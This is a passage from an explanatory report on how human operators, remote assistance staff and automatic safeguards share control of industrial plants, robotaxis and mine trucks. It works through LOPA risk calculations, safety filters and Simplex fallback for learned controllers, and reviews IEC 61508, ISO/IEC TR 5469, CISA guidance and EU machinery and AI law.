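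Uber had made such a lapse more dangerous less than five months earlier, when it cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Cruise still used two. Fortune also reports that the Uber unit had no formal safety plan. A second person might have noticed the phone or the pedestrian, although two people can get bored too. The crash supports Bainbridge's argument in part, because Uber's design depended on constant attention from someone who rarely had anything to do. But watching a video is a more deliberate lapse than losing concentration on a dull display.

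### When every car needs help at once

Robotaxi companies no longer have a person in the car to watch it drive. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) explains that Waymo has remote staff who answer requests from its cars. The car drives itself and sends a request when it encounters a particular kind of situation. The staff don't have to watch uneventful trips, but this works only if they can answer quickly.

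On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they occasionally ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledges that a "concentrated spike" in these requests caused a backlog and added to congestion in some places.

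Stanford CIS observed that some stationary robotaxis blocked others. The car at the front had to move first, so answering requests in the order they arrived might not have cleared a street. Remote staff who deal with each car separately may not know which car is at the front.

Philip Koopman, who also analysed the Cruise collision, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. But the software also affects the number of requests, and Waymo responded by announcing a fleet-wide software update, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025).

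A simple calculation shows how quickly such a backlog can build up. Suppose one person supports 100 machines, the ratio that CiDi gives for its mine trucks. Each machine needs help once every five hours, and each request takes two minutes:

100 ÷ 5 = 20 requests an hour

20 × 2 = 40 minutes of work an hour

This workload looks manageable if the requests arrive at random, because a machine then waits about two minutes on average for the person. If conditions worsen and each machine needs help every two and a half hours, each hour brings 80 minutes of work and the backlog keeps growing. If all 100 machines need help at once, the person takes 200 minutes to get through them.

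Clearing those 100 requests in ten minutes would take 20 people. In a normal hour each would have only two minutes of work, and they would soon be bored and out of practice. Sharing staff between sites is more practical. Ten people who jointly support ten fleets of 100 machines would each have the usual 40 minutes of work an hour. If one fleet lost its traffic signals, all ten people could clear its requests in 20 minutes, as long as the other fleets could wait.

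Sharing staff across sites doesn't help if the cause of a problem affects every site, as a faulty software update might. The staff must also know the roads or mines they are dealing with. A company that staffs for average demand assumes that requests are independent, much as the owners of Taum Sauk assumed that one fault would not affect all their level sensors.

The harm a stopped machine does while it waits for help also varies. A driverless truck stopped on a closed haul road mostly reduces the mine's output, unless it is blocking an emergency route, but a robotaxi stopped at a city junction can delay an ambulance. The number of people per machine should therefore depend on how long a machine can wait safely as well as how often it needs help.

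### When operators save the plant

Some plants have survived because of their operators, so these failures don't necessarily mean that plants would be safer without them. In June 1985 the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio lost the water supply that carries heat away from its reactor. An operator made matters worse by pressing the wrong two buttons. Staff then hurried to the pump rooms and got the backup pumps working by hand, restoring the water after about 12 minutes.

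In March 2011 the tsunami that led to the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi also disabled much of the cooling equipment at Fukushima Daini, about 12 kilometres away. Workers there laid roughly 9 kilometres of temporary power cable and replaced damaged motors, and within days all four reactors were safely shut down and cool. No one could have programmed that sequence of repairs in advance, because it depended on which equipment still worked after the flood.

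Nobody knows how often operators prevent accidents compared with how often they cause them. An explosion leads to an investigation, but when an operator closes a valve in time, the only record may be a line in the shift log. Counting only accidents therefore makes operators seem less reliable than they are.

Besides watching, people at both power stations went to the equipment, found out what still worked and improvised. Bainbridge considered people impressive problem solvers, but less effective under time pressure. The 12 minutes at Davis-Besse were enough for people who knew the plant well, but the 0.2 seconds in Tempe would have been too short for anyone.

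### Who should act, and when

Bainbridge divides the work between operators and automation largely by how much time a failure allows. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should do it automatically. If a failure develops within a few seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough. If no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences would be unacceptable, she says the process should not be built. With slightly more time, operators can carry out responses they have practised until they no longer need to think about them. They can diagnose an unfamiliar fault only if they can safely take several minutes to think.

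This supports having people set limits and handle exceptions instead of monitoring every action. An engineer can take a week to decide that the tank must never be more than 90 per cent full, ask colleagues to check the decision, and test it. The controller then applies the limit day and night. The operator deals with cases that the rules don't cover, such as a blocked road or a reading that contradicts another instrument.

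This arrangement is weak because it leaves people only the exceptions, the leftover tasks Bainbridge warned about. Someone who deals only with rare, difficult cases gets no practice on easy ones. She suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that is impractical. Training accurate, fast reactions requires a realistic simulator. A simple one may be enough for slower diagnosis, but it should present faults known to the trainer and not to the trainee. Operators can hardly get manual practice on EACON's cabless truck unless they can drive it remotely.

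Operators who get advice from a computer still need practice. Bainbridge says that people who follow instructions get no practice in thinking and react more slowly than people who work out the actions themselves. In one study she cites, operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer. The control-room assistants that suppliers now sell could have the same effect, although they may also find relevant information faster.

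Operators who respond correctly to nine out of ten alarms reduce the risk tenfold at best. If a company claims a larger reduction, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* classifies the alarm and the operator's response as a safety instrumented system.

Finally, the operator needs permission to stop the process. With a firm rule for when to stop, a night-shift operator doesn't have to justify the lost production. Taum Sauk and Buncefield had no such rule.

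| Task | How well people do it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits and approving rare changes | Well | Time, a second reviewer and knowledge of the process |
| Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault | Well if it develops slowly | Regular practice, instruments they can trust and several minutes or more |
| Answering a machine's request for help | Well at a steady, moderate rate | A machine that can wait safely, and extra staff for a surge |
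| Responding to an alarm | Fairly well | A defined response, few other alarms and authority to shut down |
| Watching a system that almost never fails | Poorly after about half an hour, sometimes sooner | An automatic alarm to do the detecting |
| Stopping a failure that takes a second or two | Very poorly unless already alert | An automatic response |

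## What safeguards can stand in for an absent operator?

An operator who responds well to alarms can reduce risk by a factor of ten. A company that removes the operator has to replace that reduction, usually with equipment that acts automatically.

### Multiplying the barriers

Engineers can compare the options with layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which several chemical companies developed in the 1990s. The engineers estimate how often a fault starts an accident, then multiply that frequency by each protection layer's probability of failing to stop it.

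In an example with illustrative figures, a control fault at a petrol tank starts an overflow 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The operator misses the alarm 1 time in 10, and the overfill trip fails 1 time in 200. The containment, a wall around the tank that should hold the spill, fails 1 time in 100.

| Plant | Calculation | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and separate trip | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.005 × 0.01 | 5 in 10 million |
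| No operator, same trip | 0.1 × 0.005 × 0.01 | 5 in a million |
| No operator, better trip | 0.1 × 0.0005 × 0.01 | 5 in 10 million |
| No operator, trip uses the failed sensor | 0.1 × 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 |

Without the operator, the accident rate is ten times higher. To bring it back down, the company would need a trip with a failure probability of 0.0005, which means moving from SIL 2 to SIL 3.

In the last row, the trip reads the same level sensor as the controller, so when that sensor fails, both fail and only the wall is left. The rate in this row is for the case where a failed sensor causes every control fault. If it caused only half of them, the rate would still be about 1 in 2,000. Sharing a sensor therefore raises the rate much more than removing the operator does. UKOPA (2008), the association of Britain's onshore pipeline operators, repeats the recommendation made after Buncefield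 to fit an automatic overfill system that is physically and electrically separate from the tank's gauge.

An empty site also has fewer people to hurt, though this doesn't protect the neighbours. In *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) suggest multiplying the estimated risk by 0.1 for some accidents at remote sites where people spend less than an hour a day. In the calculation, that would offset the loss of the operator. But the factor returns to 1 if people respond to an alarm by going to the area, as a travelling crew does. Bridges and colleagues add that factors below 1 have usually proved wrong in catastrophes. In one accident, two whole shifts were at the plant trying to solve a problem.

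### How far to trust the numbers

*A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009), written for Britain's safety regulator, examined 15 LOPA analyses from fuel storage sites after Buncefield. At 11 of the sites, the two main protection layers were both alarms that needed an operator to respond, so without an operator these sites would have lost both layers. Only the other four had a trip that closed the valve automatically.

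Many of the analyses used 0.1 for both the gauge's yearly failure rate and the chance of a missed alarm, the same figures as in the table above, without evidence from the site. Often one level gauge or PLC served several layers that were supposed to be independent. One company counted a failure of its gauge as a cause of overflows but relied on the same gauge's alarm to prevent them. Estimates of how often something would start an overflow ranged from once in about 4,000 years to 12 times a year, a factor of about 50,000 that the sites' different fuels and deliveries can hardly explain.

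Bridges and Dowell helped to invent LOPA and now advise companies on it. With Massello, they warn that each input is typically uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, and they call any result below 1 in 10,000 a year "meaningless". They say that nuclear designers calculated one core meltdown per million reactor-years, but about 9,000 reactor-years of operation have produced at least five, or one per 1,800. The comparison is rough, and a single tsunami presumably accounts for three of the five. But multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities as if they were independent leaves out shared causes of this kind.

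Three of the four results in the table are therefore too small to take literally. Bridges and colleagues still trust the method for comparing options, and the comparison between a shared and a separate sensor holds even with large errors in the inputs.

The move to SIL 3 is less certain, because calculations for such trips often cover only the equipment. If staff leave the better trip bypassed for 1 per cent of the year, less than four days, its probability of failure rises from 0.0005 to about 0.0105, which is in the SIL 1 range. Studies by several companies found that valves next to pressure relief valves had been left shut 1 to 4 per cent of the time, despite tags saying they should be open. An unattended plant has fewer people who might notice a shut valve or a bypassed trip.

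### Limits on a learned controller's commands

A trip acts after normal control has failed. Engineers can also stop a learned controller from causing the fault, starting with fixed limits on each command, like those at Yokkaichi. On the water tank, they might keep the inflow valve between 20 and 70 per cent open and let the controller move it by at most 2 percentage points a minute.

With that rate limit, a controller that suddenly commands the maximum needs 15 minutes to take the valve from 40 per cent to 70, which leaves time for someone to respond to an alarm. But the limits must not apply to the interlock, because closing the valve from 70 per cent at 2 points a minute would take 35 minutes.

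Fixed limits also ignore the state of the plant. A valve opening of 60 per cent may be harmless when the tank is half full and dangerous when it is nearly full. A checker, also called a safety filter, tests each command against the current state before the valve moves. One type that Schoellig and colleagues describe uses a barrier function b, which is positive inside the safe range and zero at its edge. If the level L must stay below 90 per cent, b can simply be the remaining margin, 90 − L. With one check a minute, the filter might accept a command only if

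b(next) − b(now) ≥ −0.2 × b(now)

This means the level may rise by at most a fifth of the remaining margin before the next check. At a level of 60 the margin is 30, so the level may rise by 6 points. At 85 it may rise by 1 point, and at 89 by 0.2. If the level can never rise by more than 2 points a minute, the filter changes nothing until the tank is 80 per cent full. Above that, it chooses the permitted valve opening closest to the one the controller commanded. The filter works the same way whatever produced the command, so engineers can retrain the controller without redesigning the filter.

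The calculation is harder for a real plant, because it can be too late to prevent a breach even while every reading is within its limits. If the valve takes two minutes to close, a tank that is 89.9 per cent full and filling quickly will pass 90 per cent whatever the controller does. Engineers can calculate in advance every state from which the plant can still stay within its limits, but six measurements with 100 possible values each already give a trillion combinations.

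A predictive safety filter avoids that by planning only from the current state. It searches for a series of commands that starts with the proposed one and brings the plant into a small region that engineers have already shown to be safe. If it finds one, it passes the proposed command on unchanged. Otherwise, it alters the command as little as possible. The search runs while the plant is operating, so the computer has to finish before the next command is due.

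The calculation above assumes that the trip rarely has to act, so it would not hold if a company skipped these limits and relied on the trip to catch a poor controller's mistakes. Suppose staff test the trip once a year and it has to act ten times a year. Almost every failure of the trip would then lead to an overflow within weeks, before the next test revealed it. The trip would fail about 0.01 times a year by the method Bridges and colleagues recommend. With the wall as the only other barrier, the accident rate would be 1 in 10,000 a year, 20 times the rate for an unattended plant with the same trip.

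### Handing over to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers have verified. The complex controller, which may be trained with machine learning, normally runs the process because it performs better. A monitor watches the process and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still bring the process back to safety.

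The main difficulty is choosing the moment. Suppose the tank must not pass 90 per cent, and the simple controller recovers it by closing the inflow valve. The monitor reads the level once a minute, and the sensor can be wrong by 1 point. The level can rise by 2 points before the next reading. The valve takes two minutes to close while the inflow falls steadily to zero, which adds another 2 points. The monitor must therefore hand over at

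90 − 1 − 2 − 2 = 85

The real level may be 86 when the reading is just under 85. A minute later it could be 88, and it would reach 90 as the valve closes.

The monitor needs an accurate level reading and correct values for the highest possible filling rate, the valve's closing time and the range of levels from which the simple controller can recover. An error in any of these can make the monitor fail. If wear slows the valve's closing time to six minutes, the level gains 6 points instead of 2 and peaks at 94. If the sensor sticks at 55, the monitor never hands control to the simple controller. If the valve jams open, switching controllers doesn't help, because both use the same valve. A hazardous tank therefore still needs a separate trip with its own sensor and valve.

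Engineers can protect against a wrong model by assuming the worst, but they give up some performance. To allow for a filling rate of 6 percentage points a minute, the monitor would have to hand over at 77 per cent instead of 85, and the company would lose the use of another 8 per cent of the tank. Schoellig and colleagues also describe soft limits, which a controller may briefly exceed at a penalty when a strict limit would be impossible to meet or too cautious. Soft limits might suit a target for product quality, but not the level at which petrol spills.

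Model predictive shielding, a method similar to Simplex, replaces the fixed threshold with a simulation. Before accepting a command, the computer simulates what would happen if the backup controller took over right after it. If the backup could not then keep the plant within its limits, the computer rejects the command and the backup takes over immediately.

The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the learned controller. If it returned control as soon as the level fell below 85, a faulty learned controller could push the level back up, and the two might alternate all night. Waiting until the level is down to 70 would slow the switching. After a second handover, the simple controller should probably stay in charge until somebody has found the cause.

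### When switching off is dangerous

All these safeguards need a safe state to put the plant in. For the tank, that means closing the inflow valve, and a good design does this even when something breaks. At one of the sites that Chambers and colleagues reviewed, two valves close automatically if the level signal, the control signal or the compressed air is lost. A cut wire therefore causes a shutdown instead of remaining a hidden fault. If a safe state depends on air, power or cooling water, HSE counts those supplies as part of the safety system.

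Even closing a valve can create a hazard elsewhere. A valve that shuts quickly while a ship is pumping petrol ashore can send a pressure surge back along the pipe. Chambers and colleagues found that the companies' analyses generally did not mention any difficulty with closing the valve during a delivery by ship. The analyses also left out the reliability of the ship's own pumps and valves, and of the radios between ship and shore.

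A driverless truck can usually stop if its brakes come on when the power fails. A furnace is harder to make safe. Cutting off its fuel stops the heating, but the furnace may stay hot for days, and its walls may need cooling water throughout. Any molten glass or metal inside can solidify and wreck it. Its safe state may therefore be a low flame that somebody has to keep supplied with fuel. Restarting is also dangerous, because unburnt gas can collect and explode. For one common type of boiler, Bridges and colleagues say the riskiest moment is lighting the burner while an operator stands in front of it, and they suggest moving the operator's station away.

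A power grid cannot simply be switched off, because hospitals, water pumps and other plants' cooling systems depend on it. If supply falls short, grid operators disconnect some customers in stages to keep the rest connected. As the Iberian blackout showed, a disconnection that protects one generator can make conditions worse for the others.

Some processes are safe to stop only before a certain point. Bridges and colleagues give the example of an eight-hour chemical reaction that can run out of control if the cooling fails during a critical two hours. An interlock can block that stage unless readings show that the cooling is working, and some plants first run a dummy batch to test it. A pump that breaks during the other six hours may still be broken when the critical stage begins, and at an unattended plant there may be nobody to notice. An analyst who counts only the quarter of cooling failures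 expected during the critical two hours could therefore underestimate the risk.

Designers have to choose a safe state for each stage of a process and work out how long the plant can stay in that state. They also have to decide who may restart the plant, and on what evidence.

### Frozen sensors, unfamiliar inputs and drift

An experienced operator might notice that a reading hasn't moved for an hour or that a pump sounds wrong. An unattended plant needs an instrument and a rule for every such observation.

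The best check for a frozen sensor is a different kind of measurement. For example, a tank's level gauge can be checked against the flowmeters on its inlet and outlet. If the tank holds 100 cubic metres and the inflow exceeds the outflow by 2 cubic metres a minute, the level should rise by 2 percentage points a minute. After five minutes, a frozen gauge will be 10 points behind the calculated level. This comparison is reliable only over short periods, because flowmeters have errors too. If 10 cubic metres a minute flow in and out, and the two meters are wrong by 1 per cent in opposite directions, the calculated level moves away from the real one by 12 points an hour. The comparison also cannot detect a frozen gauge while the level is steady.

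Unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect. A program can easily check whether each reading is within its training range, but the combination may still be new. A wide-open valve and a falling level may each be common in training, while a level that keeps falling for an hour with the valve wide open may never have occurred there. A similarity formula, such as the kernel on Yokogawa's rig, can compare the current state with those from training. If the current state is very unlike all of them, the monitor can hand over to the simple controller. This does not work for a false reading that looks familiar, such as one from a gauge stuck at a normal level.

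Drift appears as a slowly growing error. If a controller uses a model to predict the level, a program can compare each week's average error with the average when the controller was new. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to set performance and safety thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI. The error alone does not show whether the valve, the sensor or something else has changed. Somebody has to find the cause before retraining the model, because retraining on data from a faulty sensor would build the fault into the controller.

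The agencies also recommend comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. A program that checks for drift every 15 minutes makes 35,040 checks a year. If one check in 1,000 gives a false alarm and the plant has two real faults a year, only 2 of about 37 alarms are genuine. An operator on site could dismiss many false alarms by glancing at the gauge. At an unattended plant, every alarm requires falling back to the simple controller or sending somebody out.

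### Approving changes and practising for failure

At Taum Sauk, the person who changed the program also decided how much to test it. Under proper change control, a second person who understands the hazard has to approve the change. The team then tests the whole function and keeps the previous version in case it needs to revert. A temporary bypass needs the same approval, a time limit, and an alarm when the limit expires.

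A retrained model is a new controller even if the program around it is the same. Engineers can run the old and new models on recorded data and examine the moments when their commands differ most. They can then run the new model beside the old one without letting it control any equipment, and later let it control a single machine before they deploy it to a whole fleet. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise testing AI on separate equipment before it enters a working plant. They also recommend contracts that let the plant's owner turn AI features off and require suppliers to report signs that the AI could act wrongly.

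The same guidance recommends continuously updating models with new data, which is hard to combine with careful approval. If a model updates itself every night, the system runs on a new, untested controller each day. It would be safer to collect data continuously but release new versions only after testing them.

People also need practice, because some failures will still end with someone controlling the plant by hand. Bridges and colleagues say most companies they deal with test their safety equipment but have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms. By the formula used earlier for clean records, a company would need about 30 successful drills in a row to support the claim that operators miss no more than 1 alarm in 10. At a remote site, a realistic drill would include the drive there. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to check an AI system's output against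 other evidence, such as vibration, voltage or what they can see and hear. Running the plant on the simple controller for one shift a month would also show whether the controller's settings still suit the plant.

Attackers have targeted safety systems as well as ordinary controllers, so a safety system should be hard to reach over any network. The agencies recommend sending data out of the plant in one direction, which gives an AI system its readings without a permanent route back in. This suits AI that only gives advice. A learned controller has to send commands to the plant, but it never needs access to the safety system's program. This separation is more of a burden at unattended sites, because if nobody can reset the safety system remotely, a crew has to travel there after every false trip.

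### What the safeguards cost

False trips depend partly on how a safety system combines its sensors. Suppose each sensor has a 1 in 100 chance of missing a high level and gives a false high reading once every ten years. The table is calculated for sensors that fail independently.

| Rule for shutting down | Chance of missing a high level | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | One in 10 years |
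| Either of two sensors | 1 in 10,000 | One in 5 years |
| Both of two sensors | About 1 in 50 | Very few |
| Any two of three sensors | About 3 in 10,000 | Very few |

The last rule looks like the best compromise, but the company has to buy, calibrate and test three sensors. If 5 per cent of failures affect all the sensors at once, the chance of a miss is at least 1 in 2,000, no matter how many more it adds.

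A false trip also carries risk, because accidents can happen while a plant restarts. Bridges and colleagues say companies tend to overestimate risks and then pay for safety systems they don't need, which cause more shutdowns. They also acknowledge cases of underestimated risk, such as Buncefield, where few analysts would have expected such a large explosion.

Safeguards against a learned controller's mistakes also reduce its benefits. A filter that often alters commands, or a monitor that hands over control early, may lose much of the saving that justified the controller. Each safeguard also makes the plant more complex. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that connecting AI to a plant inevitably creates new ways for it to fail, which safety procedures have to cover. They advise first checking whether established technology would do the job.

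The table lists the safeguard for each type of failure and what it leaves uncovered.

| Failure | Safeguard | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Control fault that starts an accident | Trip with its own sensor, logic and valve | A wrong trip setting, a forgotten bypass, a cause that disables every layer |
| Unsafe command from a learned controller | Limits on value and rate of change, a checker | Errors in the checker's model or sensor readings |
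| Learned controller that is losing control of the process | Simplex handover to a verified controller | A jammed valve, a slower recovery than the monitor assumes |
| Frozen or false reading | Comparison with a different kind of measurement | Small errors, and a sensor that freezes while the process is steady |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Comparison with the training data, then fallback | False readings that look familiar |
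| Drift | Tracking of prediction errors, then fallback | Losses below the threshold, and the cause of the error |
| Faulty change to a program or model | Second approval, full test, previous version kept | Mistakes that author and reviewer share, conditions the test left out |
| Shutdown that creates another hazard | A safe state for each stage, with backup supplies | Combinations of faults that nobody foresaw |
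| Operators out of practice | Drills in manual operation | Faults that the drills never included |
| Attack through the network | Separate safety system, one-way data flow | Someone with physical access to the equipment |

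## What do safety standards and the law require?

A company has to install the safeguards described in the previous section, such as a separate trip or a fallback controller, only if a law, permit or contract requires them. Such laws, permits and contracts often refer to a technical standard.

The two main standards for safety functions, IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, are voluntary but gain legal force indirectly. HSE, Britain's safety regulator, treats IEC 61511 as good practice for process plants, so a company that works differently has to show that its method is as safe. American rules on hazardous chemicals similarly require employers to follow recognised good engineering practice.

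### From a hazard to a tested trip

IEC 61508 is the general safety standard. *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, BSI's listing for a draft of the next edition, states that the standard is meant to help committees write standards for particular industries and to cover industries that have none of their own. IEC 61511 is the version for process plants. IEC (2026) issued the complete set of its parts in June, at 1,411 pages in English and French.

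Both standards set duties for a safety system's whole life, starting with a hazard analysis. A team goes through the plant one part at a time and asks what would happen if there were too much flow, too little, none, or flow in the wrong direction. For the petrol tank in the previous section, too much inflow leads to an overflow.

The team then works out how much risk the trip has to remove. With an operator and a containment wall but no trip, that tank would have one accident in 10,000 years. If the company tolerates only 5 accidents in 10 million years, the trip has to reduce the risk 200-fold, which requires SIL 2. Without the operator, it has to reduce the risk 2,000-fold, which requires SIL 3. Regulators or the company, not IEC 61508, decide how much risk is tolerable, and the SIL depends on that decision.

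Next, the company specifies what the trip must detect, how fast it must act, which state is safe and who may reset it. Engineers build the trip and test it against this specification before the tank holds any petrol, and someone independent of the project reviews the work. According to IEC (2026), the next edition will add requirements on reviewers' independence and more detailed requirements on staff competence. Any later change requires the company to return to the hazard analysis. At Taum Sauk, anyone repeating that analysis would have had to ask why both backup probes needed to be wet for a minute.

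After start-up, the main duty is the proof test, which looks for faults that nobody would otherwise notice until the trip had to act. Suppose the trip develops such a fault once in 100 years, a rate λ of 0.01 a year, and staff test it at intervals of T years. A fault can appear at any time between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The average probability that the trip fails when needed is therefore about

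λT / 2

| Proof test | Calculation | Probability of failure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year, finds every fault | 0.01 × 1 / 2 | 0.005 | SIL 2 |
| Every three years, finds every fault | 0.01 × 3 / 2 | 0.015 | SIL 1 |
| Every year, misses a fifth of faults | 0.008 × 1 / 2 + 0.002 × 20 / 2 | 0.024 | SIL 1 |

The last row assumes that the missed faults stay in the trip until the company replaces it after 20 years. A crew might miss them, for example, by checking the level switch without closing the valve. Testing is particularly difficult at remote sites, because every test needs a journey and may stop production. A trip that met SIL 2 when it was installed can drop to SIL 1 without any change to the equipment.

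### How the standards treat AI

The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, has almost nothing on AI. Its software part lists one narrow use, AI that corrects faults, and marks it "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards.

In 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition. The report confirms that mature safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. Because it is a technical report, it gives engineers a way to classify AI but imposes no requirements for using it.

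The classification has two scales. One describes the AI's role. The examples in this table are drawn from earlier sections.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, able to decide automatically | A vision model that stops a truck for a person |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, unable to decide | A model that checks a trip's sensors for faults |
| B1, B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system | A language model that drafts a trip's program |
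| C | Outside the safety system, but able to affect it indirectly | A controller whose mistakes make a trip act more often |
| D | Outside the safety system and prevented from affecting it | An assistant that only reads copied plant data |

The other scale describes how fully engineers can assure the technology's safety. Class I technology can meet existing safety standards. Class II cannot fully meet them, but extra methods of design and testing can make up the difference. For class III, no known methods would reduce the risk enough. A simple formula whose numbers an engineer can check may be class I. A deep neural network is more likely to be class II or III, although the ordinary code that runs it can be class I.

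TR 5469 offers no solution for class III AI at levels A to C. At level D, it accepts AI of any class and applies the existing standards to the safety system. It also allows an AI to keep learning in service only at level D, because testing provides little evidence about a function that keeps changing.

The boundary between levels C and D therefore determines whether a plant may use a neural network that nobody can fully assure. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. That describes almost any process controller backed by a trip, including the one at Yokkaichi. The plant's owner could argue for level D by showing that fixed limits on the valve keep the trip from acting more often than the hazard analysis assumed. An assessor might accept this, but would be relying on judgement rather than a rule.

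TR 5469 also warns that relying on a human supervisor instead does not always reduce the risk and can add to it. It gives the example of a driver who takes over from a cautious automated car because they have not noticed black ice.

### Two standards that depend on each other

ISO/IEC TS 22440, a three-part technical specification, is meant to turn this classification into requirements, but it was still unfinished in 2026. DIN, the German standards body, lists part 1, on requirements, in its catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* as a project begun in February 2025. ISO/IEC list part 3, on examples, as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

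The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along. IEC registered the final draft of part 2, on hardware, on 29 May 2026. The catalogue entries for parts 1 and 3 list 13 November 2026 as the close of voting but give no result. The 61508 Association, a British industry group, expects the new edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*.

In the draft scope that BSI published, the new edition of IEC 61508 covers class I software in full and class II software only in combination with TS 22440. If the new edition comes out before TS 22440, suppliers of class II software will have a standard that refers to requirements that aren't yet final. The draft offers no way to comply for class III software, although a company may still assign a SIL to the computer that runs it. The final text could differ.

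Other changes may matter sooner to ordinary plants. IEC (2026) lists new requirements for software development tools and for repeating old tests after each change, along with separate guidance on systems driven by data. The tool requirements look relevant to language models that write PLC programs, but engineers who rely on these models will still need to check the programs.

### What the security agencies advise

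CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025) is guidance that American and Australian agencies wrote with partners from five other countries. Its four principles are that companies should understand AI and its risks, consider whether the plant needs it, set up rules for governing and testing it, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

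The guidance on direct control is to limit how far AI runs equipment without a human in the loop, both for safety and because AI may respond too slowly. The controller at Yokkaichi moves two valves without approval while operators watch the process. The guidance is vague enough that a reader could take it as a warning against this arrangement or as permission for it within narrow bounds.

The agencies also warn that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice. For AI that rewrites control logic, they therefore suggest involving a person at defined points, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold or differs from a second sensor's. This is easier than constant monitoring, but it helps only if the process leaves the person time to respond.

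Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. The guidance is firmest about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It doesn't forbid them for other work, and places them mainly in business systems, a level above the systems that run the plant.

Some of the less prominent advice would help investigators. Companies should list every AI component and everything that relies on it, and log the AI's actions under its own identity. After an accident, the log would show, for example, whether the AI, a person or the ordinary control program had moved a valve.

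None of this guidance is law. CISA and its partners state that it is voluntary and imposes no requirements. A court or regulator could still cite it as evidence of what a careful operator should have known.

### Learned safety functions under European machinery law

The EU's Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Before a machine reaches a customer, the manufacturer must assess its risks, reduce them, document the work and declare that the machine meets the Regulation's safety requirements. For most machines, manufacturers can do this themselves.

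An outside body approved by a national authority has to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, as well as any learned safety function built into a machine. A camera system that stops a robot arm when a person comes near would be a typical case. The Regulation also requires that such a machine stay within its defined task and space, that it record data on its safety decisions, and that people be able to correct it at any time.

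The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a model that keeps learning in the factory. A model's behaviour no longer evolves once the manufacturer has trained it and fixed its weights, but excluding such models would exempt most of the learned safety components on sale.

A separate rule requires driverless mobile machines to have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from a distance and stop the machine, restart it or move it to a safe position. The rule doesn't limit how many machines one person may supervise.

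### The AI Act's duty of human oversight

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems. An industrial system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that needs outside assessment under certain European product laws, such as those on lifts or pressure equipment. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

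Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when something is wrong, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be made aware that people tend to trust machines too much. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

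Article 14 requires oversight measures to suit the risk and the system's degree of autonomy. It does not require a person to approve each command or watch continuously. A stop button would satisfy the wording on stopping, but the experiments and accidents described earlier suggest that it does little good if a failure takes one second and the person needs ten to respond.

### What changed in July 2026

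The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as water and electricity supply |
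| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for safety components of products such as pressure equipment, and new AI requirements for machinery |
| 2 August 2030 | The same duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The Omnibus also took machinery out of the main part of the AI Act, so Article 14 will no longer apply to it directly. The European Commission has to write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body that follows workplace safety in Europe, explains that manufacturers should no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. Until the new requirements apply, a learned safety component in a machine has to meet only the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements.

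A new definition of "safety component" may exempt more systems. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and the Omnibus's preamble says this excludes AI meant solely for automation or better performance. But a component still counts, whatever its purpose, if its failure endangers people or property.

A manufacturer that has sold at least one unit of a high-risk model before the deadline may also keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. It is unclear whether retraining a learned controller on another year's data would count as such a change.

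### Western Australia's driverless mines

Western Australia's mining regulator published a code of practice on mobile autonomous mining in 2015, when driverless trucks were already running in the Pilbara.

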